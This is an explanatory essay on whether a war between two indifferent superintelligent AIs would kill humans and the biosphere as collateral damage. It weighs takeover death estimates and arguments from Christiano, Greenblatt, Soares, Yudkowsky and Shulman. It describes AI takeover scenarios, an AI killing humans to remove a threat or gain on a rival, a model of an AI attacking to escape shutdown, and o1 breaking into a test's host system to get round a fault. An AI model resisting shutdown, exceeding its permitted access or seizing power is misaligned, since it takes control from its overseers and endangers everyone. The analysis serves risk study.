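# Would a war between superintelligent AIs destroy humanity and the biosphere as a side effect?

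## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and engineering. None exists yet. Suppose two of about equal strength share the Earth, and each has its own use for the planet's energy, minerals and factories. Suppose also that both are indifferent, meaning neither places any value, positive or negative, on what happens to humans. They might fight over those resources. Would the fight kill all humans, and perhaps most other living things, even if neither side targeted them?

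When bombs aimed at a bridge kill people who live beside it, armies call the deaths collateral damage. In a war between two superintelligent AIs, collateral destruction is death or ecological damage that a combatant causes while pursuing another aim, without trying to cause or avoid it. A human air force usually makes some effort to spare the people by the bridge, but an indifferent AI would make none unless the effort happened to serve its own ends.

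This worry is part of an older one, that a superintelligence could harm people without being hostile to them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that it could do so as a by-product, for example by consuming resources people need. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants in a valley that an engineer floods for a hydroelectric scheme, without any ill will towards the ants.

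Hawking's example has one engineer, and the familiar version of the danger has one AI. That AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others. An AI takeover follows, in which misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals are not the ones their makers intended) gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. The order of events is less clear with two equally powerful AIs. Neither starts with a decisive advantage, and one may gain it only by winning the war. Or the two may already hold all the power between them and fight over how to divide it, in which case humans lost control before the first attack.

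Nobody has observed a war between superintelligent AIs, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models, physical limits, and studies of the closest human cases, such as nuclear war and power grid failures.

### Why there might be more than one

The leading AI developers are very close to each other in capability. In October 2026 a model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score kept by the research group Epoch AI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A month later two newer models led the index, again one from each company. Neither is a superintelligence. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave them and four other models real tasks from Epoch's work, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

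The next tier is also close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026, the best model that anyone can download, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka adds that companies may have reached such scores sooner with private models, so the true gap could be wider.

If progress stayed steady, with gaps this small, several superintelligences would probably appear within months of each other. But Rendall and colleagues describe a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and the cycle speeds up. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the ordinary pace, a 93-day lead would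 equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress, which might be enough that no other AI could match the leader.

There are also reasons to expect leads to shrink. Rendall and colleagues report that some expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, while sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. The closeness of the race in 2026 therefore makes a world with several rival superintelligences plausible, but does not show that it is the most likely outcome.

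The scenario with two indifferent AIs also assumes that alignment failed at least twice, or that one failure produced two systems with different goals. This is because Rendall and colleagues expect the most powerful AIs to come from states that want more influence abroad, and an AI that faithfully served such a state would care about at least some people.

### What kills people, and what is left afterwards

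People could die in this scenario from the fighting, from what the winner does later, or because an AI decides to kill them.

Deaths from the fighting include slow ones. If one AI cuts off a continent's electricity to stop its rival's computers, the people who die that winter from lack of heat or clean water are casualties of the war, even if the attacks ended in autumn. So are people poisoned by factories that an AI built to win the war.

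The winner could also kill people after the war through industrial expansion, meaning rapid growth of the factories, power supply and computing that AIs build and run. An AI with no rival left might still cover farmland with power plants. Hawking's flooded valley is an example of industrial expansion rather than war, because the engineer has no enemy. Two AIs that divided the planet without ever fighting could kill people in the same way.

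An AI might kill humans deliberately without hating them, because it calculated that they could sabotage its data centres, help its rival or build a third superintelligence. Even during a war, such killing would not be collateral, because the people would be the target.

In real cases, it would sometimes be hard to tell whether to attribute deaths to the war or to the winner's expansion. A useful test is to ask what would have happened without the war. The war caused the deaths if the winner would otherwise have left those people alone. If the winner's expansion would have killed them ten years later anyway, the war mainly changed when they died, and a peace treaty between the AIs would have given them ten more years.

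"Destroy humanity and the biosphere" also covers outcomes of very different size. A war might kill a great many people, drive humans extinct, or ruin the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the conditions that sustain them. Even a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of the roughly eight billion people alive would leave about 80 million, close to the population of Germany. Extinction requires that every remaining group die too, including people on remote islands and in stocked bunkers, or that the survivors never recover.

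Human extinction and the loss of the biosphere could each happen without the other. Two warring AIs could destroy the biosphere by wrecking the atmosphere and the oceans, while one of them kept a few thousand people alive in sealed shelters because it had some use for them. A weapon that infected only humans could instead kill everyone and leave the forests standing. In many places the forests would spread, since nobody would be left to cut them down.

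Evidence for one outcome is therefore weak evidence for the next. A study finding that billions would starve after a nuclear war supports a forecast of mass death but leaves open whether anyone would survive. An argument that AIs would kill all humans does not necessarily apply to other species, such as whales.

### Why rivals might fight or settle

Whether the two AIs go to war depends on whether they can find a better alternative. The standard account of that choice comes from political science. Wars recur despite the damage they do, and in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would not agree to the same division of the spoils without fighting.

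In his example, two players can split $100 if they agree. Either can instead choose war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than war, which leaves a wide range of possible deals.

In general, let the whole prize be 1, let p be the probability that A wins a war, and let c_A and c_B be the losses A and B suffer from fighting. A expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. That range is c_A + c_B wide, the total loss from the war. The result assumes that the players do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize finely.

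Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational rivals might still fight. One is private information. If each player in the example is sure of winning, each values war at $80, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. They could compare their strength openly, but each gains by bluffing. The other reason is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides like now won't hold if one will later have a reason to break it, as it may when its power is growing. Fearon gave less weight to prizes that can't be divided, and Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are commitment problems too.

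Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model of war between states to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. It argues that both problems would be unusually severe in such a conflict because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. Whether superintelligences facing each other would handle these problems better or worse is a separate dispute.

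### The cost that neither side counts

We can extend Fearon's example by adding a farmer who lives where the two players would fight but has no part in their quarrel. The farmer may lose everything in a war, but the range of acceptable deals still runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, and neither term includes the farmer's loss. Economists call a loss that falls on someone outside the decision an externality.

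Suppose the bargaining fails and the players fight. They have two methods that offer the same chance of victory. The first costs $20 and leaves the farm alone, while the second costs $19 and poisons the valley. An indifferent player takes the second because it saves a dollar and the player gives no weight to the damage.

Suppose instead that the bargaining succeeds. The players take $50 each without fighting, which is more than the $30 each expected from war. But if the $100 was the value of the farmer's land and water, the farmer is still ruined. An agreement like this, in which rivals divide resources or power and end or prevent fighting, is called a settlement. This one is efficient in the economist's sense, because no other division would make one player better off without making the other worse off, but that standard counts only the two players and ignores the farmer. A peace between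 AIs can likewise be efficient for them and still kill every bystander, and so can a war that both sides fight with as little waste as they can.

Something similar happens in human wars. Fearon mentions a separate group of explanations for war, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He left these out of his model, though he thought them very important in practice. Human leaders do eventually feel some of that harm because they need people to fight, work and pay taxes, but two AIs with their own robots and power plants would not.

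The farmer could bargain only with something to offer or threaten. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power for a related reason. Strategic models of conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because when the difference in power is large enough, the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The theory may therefore describe two superintelligences well but include humans only as part of what the two are dividing.

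Goldstein also argues that limits on war, such as sparing civilians or leaving cities alone, depend partly on the enemies being alike, because each side has civilians and cities of its own to protect. AIs may have neither, which would make such limits lopsided and hard to agree on in a war between AIs and humans. The point also applies to a war between two AIs. Neither would have civilians for the other to threaten, so the usual reason for each side to hold back in return for the other doing the same would be missing.

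This is strictly true only of AIs that are indifferent to humans and don't need them. If one of the combatants still relied on human engineers to run its power stations, it would try to keep them alive because their deaths would weaken it. Similarly, an AI that needs a mine or a cool climate has a reason to protect it, and people living nearby may benefit. An AI that cared about humans even slightly would give some weight to harm to them, but that might not be enough to outweigh the disadvantages of sparing them.

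Indifference to people removes a reason for restraint, but it doesn't give an AI a reason to do harm. Two indifferent AIs might kill almost nobody if they fought entirely by breaking into each other's computers in a few isolated data centres. The number of deaths would depend on what the AIs attack, which weapons they use and how much they build in order to win.

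## The view that conflict makes sparing humans too expensive

In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that a war between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

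Christiano was replying to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who had written that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone for their resources. Christiano thought this possible but less likely than death through conflict. He argued that AIs at peace would gain so little by killing people that even a slight preference for human survival would stop them, but that during a war they might be unable to act on that preference.

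### What sparing humans costs in peacetime

An AI that keeps humans, or the biosphere, alive gives up some share of its resources or prospects. Christiano guessed that for a society of AIs at peace, this share would be between a billionth and a trillionth of everything they could ever acquire.

The main disadvantage of sparing humans is delay. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as they could would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow them by closer to a month than a year. Even a civilisation that expects to last billions of years would lose something by waiting, because the universe is expanding and some distant galaxies would move out of reach. But the galaxies lost in a month would be a tiny fraction of the total.

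Killing people would bring the AIs two smaller gains. They could harvest the biosphere for energy, a gain Christiano called a rounding error, and they would no longer have to guard against human sabotage. Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the danger from humans negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on many other things that bring them no power. An AI with similarly mixed motives could easily devote a billionth of its resources to keeping humans alive.

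Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt guessed that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their long-run resources. In the discussion under the piece, Greenblatt explained that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause if necessary while it moved people into them, and then carry on.

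Shelters would not protect the forests and oceans outside. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a faint wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans. To leave the Earth largely intact, it would have to do more of its building in space, which Greenblatt estimated would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. In peacetime the extra delay would still lose the AI only roughly a billionth of its resources, but in a race against a rival it could be ruinous.

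### What a few days are worth in a war

Although going a few days faster gains the AIs as a group almost nothing, Christiano pointed out that it can gain one of them a much larger share at another's expense. An AI at war may therefore build so fast that it ruins the human habitat, or seize the land and power stations that people depend on, even if it would prefer to leave people alone.

Suppose two AIs control equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every 30 days. If one stops building for two days to move people to safety, it will always be two days behind, with about 95.5 percent as much industry as its rival, or 48.8 percent of the total. If it stops for 30 days, it will be one doubling behind, with only a third of the total.

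In general, if industry doubles every T days and one AI pauses for d days, that AI's share is 1 / (1 + 2^(d/T)).

War could widen a small lead, because the stronger side can destroy some of the weaker side's factories and pull further ahead. One way to represent this is to divide the prize in proportion to the fourth power of each side's strength, which changes the formula to 1 / (1 + 2^(4d/T)). If the winner takes everything, the same percentages can represent each side's chance of winning.

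| Length of one AI's pause | Its share of total industry | Its share of the prize under the fourth-power rule |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 50% |
| 2 days | 48.8% | about 45% |
| 30 days | 33% | about 6% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how fast such industry would grow or how much of an advantage the bigger side would have in a war, and an AI that holds back loses less ground when growth is slower. If industry doubled once a year, an AI that paused for 30 days would still have 48.6 percent of the total.

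Even so, an AI would have to give up far more to spare humans in war than in peace. In the mildest case in the table, the AI that pauses for two days ends up with 2.3 percent less than it would otherwise have had, which is about 23 million times the billionth it would give up in peacetime. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its holdings for humans could pause for less than a hundredth of a second, and one willing to give up a thousandth could pause for about two hours. Sparing the biosphere would be harder still. If it required the equivalent of a full year's pause, the AI would keep about 0.02 percent of the total.

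If both AIs pause for the same length of time, neither falls behind, so two AIs that cared slightly about humans would prefer a joint pause to a race that killed everyone. But each would gain by building in secret while the other waited. An AI that paused alone might lose ground and save nobody, since its rival's factories would ruin the same air and water. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither broke it. A joint pause would work only if each AI could check on the other or make its own promise binding. Fearon described this commitment problem between states.

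An AI would have the strongest incentive to seize what people need at the start of a war, when most of the world's power stations and factories might still be serving humans. Taking over plants equal to 10 percent of its own industry would help it as much as a head start of about four days. After ten doublings, or 300 days in the example, its industry would be about a thousand times larger, and the same plants would add only a hundredth of a percent.

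Shelters would take a smaller share of the AI's resources in the same way. The example probably overstates how much sparing people would hold the AI back, because it treats sparing them as a halt to all building. An AI with a large industry could assign a small part of it to keeping people alive while the rest carried on. Much depends on when the Earth becomes unlivable. If waste heat became deadly only after many doublings, shelters would by then take very little of the AI's resources, but if the fighting destroyed food and water supplies in the first month, the AI would have to keep people alive when it had the fewest resources available.

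Soares doubted there would be drawn-out fights over resources, and thought the disagreement came from different views on how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage.

### Attacking humans to gain on a rival

Rivalry might also lead a combatant to attack humans on purpose. Christiano thought this more likely for weaker AIs, which might carry out threats to make humans back down, or might find killing people easier than making sure they were harmless. The advantage gained, like a few days of extra growth, would be trivial in peacetime but could decide a contest between equals.

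Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models mathematically when an AI would turn on humans. The AI earns a reward r in each period and values each later period at γ times the one before, so an AI with γ close to 1 is patient. As long as it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p in each period, and its expected total is r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If it attacks, it loses a one-off amount C but is safe from shutdown from then on, so its expected total is γr / (1 − γ) − C.

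With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward, and attacking is worth 99 periods' reward minus any reward lost in the attack. The AI therefore gains by attacking if it loses less than about 49 periods' reward in doing so. In the model, an attack always succeeds and the AI places no value on avoiding harm to humans.

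This model has only one AI. Saklakov suggests that one of two misaligned AIs "might confront humans first to get an advantage over the other". Saklakov also conjectures, more broadly, that some conflict will follow if even one of several AIs would lose nothing by seizing power. Saklakov proves neither claim and leaves the analysis of several AIs to future work.

The suggestion fits easily into the model, because a lead over a rival would be an additional benefit of attacking humans, and the AI would accept greater losses to gain it. But a rival could also increase those losses by striking while the attacker was busy with humans. Confrontation in this sense also doesn't have to be lethal, since an AI that only disabled its own off switch would count as confronting humans.

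### Estimates of how many people would die

Several people have estimated how many humans would die in an AI takeover, but none of them estimated the toll of a war between two superintelligences. A takeover could happen without such a war.

Christiano wrote in 2023 that a takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, and advised readers to treat such estimates as having half a significant figure. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano still thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition. Christiano added that others might die shortly afterwards if humans could not maintain a habitable environment.

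Christiano has become much more worried that a takeover could come soon. According to Wells, Christiano said that if AI development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip". In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the coming year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

Greenblatt estimated that if an AI takeover happened, about 50 percent of people would die on average across the possible outcomes, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. The extinction figure includes any extinction the takeover causes in the following 300 years, so it combines deaths in the fighting with deaths from what the winners do later.

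The largest part of the estimate concerns industrial expansion. Greenblatt thought it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that the AIs have such a motive and it is enough. After some adjustments, Greenblatt put the chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people at about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

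If expansion did not cause extinction, Greenblatt expected the takeover itself to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt added an 8 percent chance that the AIs would cause many deaths because they wanted to kill people or do something equally bad to them, with extinction in half of those cases.

A race between AIs enters this calculation through the 20 percent. Greenblatt listed three conditions under which a small motive would fail:

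- The AI is so impatient that a month's delay costs it far more than a millionth of what it values.
- Several AIs are in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, and sparing humans would cost any one of them a substantial share of its resources.
- The AI makes a mistake, or never gets round to acting on such a minor priority.

Greenblatt gave one figure for all three, so the race accounts for only part of it. But in a war between AIs that could not agree on a joint pause, the race would be certain, and small motives would offer little protection. Humans would then depend mainly on the 30 percent chance, on Greenblatt's figures, that the AIs have a large motive, meaning that they would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. The chance that expansion kills most people would rise from about 25 percent to about 70 percent, if the race lasted long enough to ruin the human habitat.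 Even a willingness to give up a thousandth might be too little, since in the example above it allows a pause of only two hours.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people. Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence either wipes humans out or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These probabilities give the 89 percent figure if the first two cases are the takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average.

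Levin's main reason is that humans would fight back. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids limit losses until they break, after which deaths rise very quickly. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

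The argument from resistance supports a high death toll, but mostly from deliberate killing. It also works best for an AI that is only somewhat stronger than humanity. If a superintelligence could contain human resistance with almost no effort, as Christiano assumes, it would have no need to exterminate anyone. The comparison with airliners is also weak, because an airliner's passengers are all in the same crash, while eight billion people live in very different places. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, which is the kind of intermediate outcome that Levin considers unlikely.

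### Whether the AIs would care at all

Christiano's argument depends on the AIs caring a little about humans. Two wholly indifferent AIs would not give up even a billionth of their resources to spare humans, so peace between them might only delay the deaths. An AI that would give up half its prospects to save humanity would pause even in the middle of a race. War therefore affects whether people live only if the AIs care enough to spare them in peacetime, but not enough to make the larger sacrifice that sparing them would require during a war.

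Christiano gave several reasons to expect AIs to care at least a little about humans. Humans are the one known example of highly intelligent minds, and Christiano thought they would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures. Their preferences are also messy and have many parts, so it would be surprising if none favoured others. AIs learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for treating people well. Christiano could imagine putting the chance that AIs would care slightly about humans as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

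An AI that did not care about people might still have something to gain by sparing them. Greenblatt's 85 percent includes the possibility that someone else rewards it for doing so, such as an alien civilisation that it meets later and that values human survival. It also includes acausal trade, in which two parties that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

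Sceptics find both reasons far less convincing. One reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, mostly from trade with aliens. The reader thought training would have to go very well to produce an AI that cared about humans in the right way, and an AI trained that well would not have taken over. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 10 to 15 percent lowers the chance that a small motive to spare humans exists and works from about 70 percent to about 10 percent.

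Another objection is that an AI could care slightly about the Earth, preferring a living one to an empty one, and still prefer an extra galaxy to both. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposed that preserving the Earth required the AI to give up one galaxy, which might be a billionth of the total but still contains a hundred billion stars. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

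Greenblatt replied that the estimate concerned a different kind of caring, where the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however many it had. People often behave like this. Even someone who tries to maximise total welfare would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But Greenblatt conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. The disagreement is therefore partly about how a superintelligence's preferences would be structured, which nobody can yet observe.

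An AI could also care about humans in a way that doesn't keep them alive. Soares argued that most of the many ways to care about weaker beings would not preserve people as they are. For example, an AI might scan people's brains and store the copies, which Greenblatt thought could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt counts this as death if the person would still object after thinking it over. In a war, an AI would have even more reason to choose a substitute that uses so few resources.

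Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic, putting the chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at about 35 percent. Greenblatt gave about a 75 percent chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, if they cared about such trade and nobody outbid the humans' benefactors. Greenblatt also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from roughly 25 percent to 35 percent, but left the chance of extinction at about 25 percent.

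All of these probabilities are guesses, as are the billionth and the trillionth, and only the arithmetic connecting them is firm. To spare humans in peacetime, an AI could give up a thousand times more than Christiano supposed and still give up far less than it would by pausing for two days in the example. That contrast therefore doesn't depend on the exact figure. The probability that an AI cares matters much more, and published guesses for it range from about 10 to 85 percent.

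A long rivalry might also gradually eliminate the AIs' concern for humans. If the AIs kept designing successors during the war, the designs that devoted no resources to humans would grow slightly faster and win slightly more often, and after many generations they might be the only ones left. A far-sighted AI could prevent this by fighting without restraint and acting on its concern once it had won, but that would help only the people still alive at the end.

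## The view that indifferent AIs would kill humans with or without a war

The argument that Christiano was answering does not involve a war. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity and all other sentient life that began on Earth. If he is right, a war between two such AIs would mostly kill people whom the AIs would have killed anyway.

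### What an indifferent AI would use

An AI could burn living things for the energy they store, just as animals eat plants and one another. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day, though he had not checked the figure for years. The extra energy would let an AI think or build slightly faster, and so reach a few galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

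By that estimate, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as it receives from sunlight in ten days. This is tiny compared with what the Sun gives off over billions of years, but Soares argued that a superintelligence could harvest the biosphere as well as mine asteroids. If the AI doesn't care what lives on Earth, it gains by harvesting the biosphere whenever that yields more energy than the harvesting uses.

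An AI could kill almost everything on Earth just by blocking the sunlight. Soares imagined a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures its output, and wrote that the biosphere would then freeze. Whether it froze would depend on the design, because the collectors would give off waste heat as infrared radiation, which might warm the Earth. But plants can't grow on infrared, so most animals would starve even if the Earth stayed warm.

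One commenter doubted that the solar system contains enough material for a Dyson sphere. Another replied that Mercury, Venus and Mars would supply enough, and that a far smaller screen could block the light that reaches Earth. Those three planets would make a shell about 4 millimetres thick if spread over a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. But an AI would probably finish a Dyson sphere late in its industrial expansion. Christiano thought damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation was a much more important danger.

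Soares also argued that an AI would have a reason to kill people on purpose, even in peacetime, because they might build a rival superintelligence. He thought killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all while they tried to evade it.

This second reason is weaker than the argument from energy. A commenter noted that the AI could remove the threat by destroying human technology, since eight billion people without computers would not build a superintelligence soon. Some people might survive that, although most depend on global supply chains for food and medicine.

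People sometimes object that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answered that cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their matter into anything more useful. Horses lost their economic use when cars arrived, and their numbers fell dramatically. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. Humans could survive in the same way, but only if the AI valued having them around more than whatever it could make from their bodies.

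### Why Soares doubts that a war would last

Soares doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources because he thought one of them might soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. This could happen if industry doubled every 30 days, as in the earlier example. An AI with a 93-day lead, the gap Raschka measured between a public Anthropic model and the best downloadable one, would have about 8.6 times as much industry as its rival. Under the fourth-power rule, the rival could expect to win only about 0.02 percent of the prize.

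Fast growth therefore supports Christiano's argument, because a pause would be ruinous for an AI with an equal rival, but also weakens it by making an equal rival less likely. At that speed, a long war requires two AIs that started within days or weeks of each other, or a weaker AI that can steal the leader's discoveries.

One commenter thought that AIs would probably go from human level to superintelligence in less than six months, but still put the probability of competing groups at up to 80 percent. The commenter doubted that this competition would help humans. Colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting each other, and the commenter thought rival AIs would very likely coordinate well enough to take power from humanity.

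Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, later called it "a hard call" whether a single AI would dominate. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that several AIs might instead merge, build a joint successor, or respect one another's property while ignoring humans' property. Soares and Yudkowsky's forecast that humans would die therefore doesn't depend on a single AI winning quickly.

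### The price of Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky had already made an argument that applies to any number of AIs. He was answering people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and say superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

His argument starts from how little of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Earth, with radius R, blocks light over a disc of area πR². At Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth receives a fraction R² / (4d²) of the total. With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI with a complete Dyson sphere would lose that share of its energy by leaving a hole for Earth.

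Yudkowsky put the wealth of the French businessman Bernard Arnault at $170 billion, and the same share of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to a stranger who asked, but he wouldn't, because he doesn't want to. Yudkowsky argues that the solar system is likewise so large that an AI would lose little by sparing Earth, but that this gives the AI no reason to do so.

The comparison is imperfect because humans would be asking to keep something they already had. Many people who would refuse to give a stranger money would hesitate to take the same amount from the stranger's pocket, because they care about fairness or fear the consequences. But a wholly indifferent AI would not care about fairness, and humans would be too weak to make it fear the consequences.

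Humans might instead try to trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the countries of Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its advantage is larger in buns. If it bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

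Ricardo's law shows that trade can be better than no trade, but not that it is better than conquest. A country might gain more by seizing another country's land and putting its own workers there. Superintelligences would gain by leaving humans their sunlight only if humans used it to make something the superintelligences valued more than anything they could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if humans could do this.

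The argument also assumes that at least one AI wants all the light it can get. An AI content with a solar panel in the woods would leave plenty for everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another. He also argued that training AIs on harder problems makes them more persistent. His example was a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 got into the system running the test and started a new copy of the program that printed the text.

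An AI's persistence in solving a puzzle is weak evidence that it would want all of a star's energy. Yudkowsky's point about repeated attempts is stronger, especially in a world with many AIs. Even if a hundred superintelligences were content with what they had, Earth would still lose its sunlight if one expansionist AI took it and none of the others cared enough to stop it.

Yudkowsky applied his conclusion to "a bunch of superintelligences" as well as to one. If several AIs divided the Sun, the AI that controlled the light in Earth's direction would lose a larger fraction of its energy by sparing Earth than a sole owner would. With ten equal shares, it would give up 4.5 parts in a billion, ten times the sole owner's fraction. An AI with even a small concern for Earth could still easily give up that much, but an indifferent one would refuse to give up even the smaller fraction.

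Keeping only humans alive would take much less energy. Yudkowsky put the power used by a human body at 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing food would take more. An AI that kept people in shelters could therefore take almost all of Earth's sunlight for itself.

### Shulman's objections

Yudkowsky used his sunlight argument only against the claim that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. Soares drew a broader conclusion, which the researcher Carl Shulman challenged in the same discussion. Shulman agreed with almost everything in Christiano's reply.

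Shulman argued that an AI might have practical reasons to spare people even if it didn't care about them. Humans could be useful for trade or science, and the AI might be unsure how other powerful beings would respond if it killed them. Sparing people would take such a small share of its resources that even weak reasons could be enough.

He also disputed that killing humans would be easier than guarding them. AIs that ran the whole economy would already have capable robots everywhere. Several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's body, and all the guards together would use far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources.

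Soares had partly answered the point about trade in his original post, where he wrote that a sufficiently capable AI could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner. His main reply to Shulman was that the discussion had moved away from his topic, which was why an indifferent AI would kill people. He agreed that predicting everyone's death also requires an argument that AIs won't care. He also accepted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he did not claim high confidence that humanity wouldn't get a small future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid.

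They also disagreed about how much this uncertainty matters. Shulman said most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be misleading to tell them that death is almost certain if it isn't. Soares rejected the charge because he saw no plausible future for humanity after such a takeover that didn't involve something he would call death.

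Shulman's guards would not save anyone from a wholly indifferent AI, which would kill people if that took even slightly fewer resources than guarding them. If the AI has some small reason to keep people alive, the guards make it unlikely that fear of a new superintelligence would outweigh that reason. But guarding people would be harder in a war, because both AIs would need their robots elsewhere and either might help humans sabotage the other.

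Soares and Yudkowsky later added examples of how an AI could care about people without preserving them as they are. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from their book's supplement, they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably change them in some ways too. It might also decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

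Several of Soares and Yudkowsky's other examples leave humans alive, for instance on a small habitable world where the AI also satisfies their wishes for revenge. These examples make a good future look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence for extinction. Soares and Yudkowsky still write, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, most likely by consuming the Earth for resources.

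### How much risk a war would add

If humans would almost certainly die anyway, a war between AIs can add very little to their risk of extinction. Let b be the chance that humans would die out even without a serious conflict between AIs, c the chance of such a conflict, and q the chance that it would kill the humans who would otherwise have survived. Then:

Extra risk from conflict = c × q × (1 − b)

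The last term is there because a war can add to the risk only if humans would otherwise have survived. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a serious conflict, and a 50 percent chance that such a conflict kills people who would otherwise have survived. These inputs, like the values of b below, are illustrative.

| Risk of extinction without conflict (b) | Extra risk from conflict | Total risk |
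|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 11% | about 36% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| 95% | under 1% | just under 96% |

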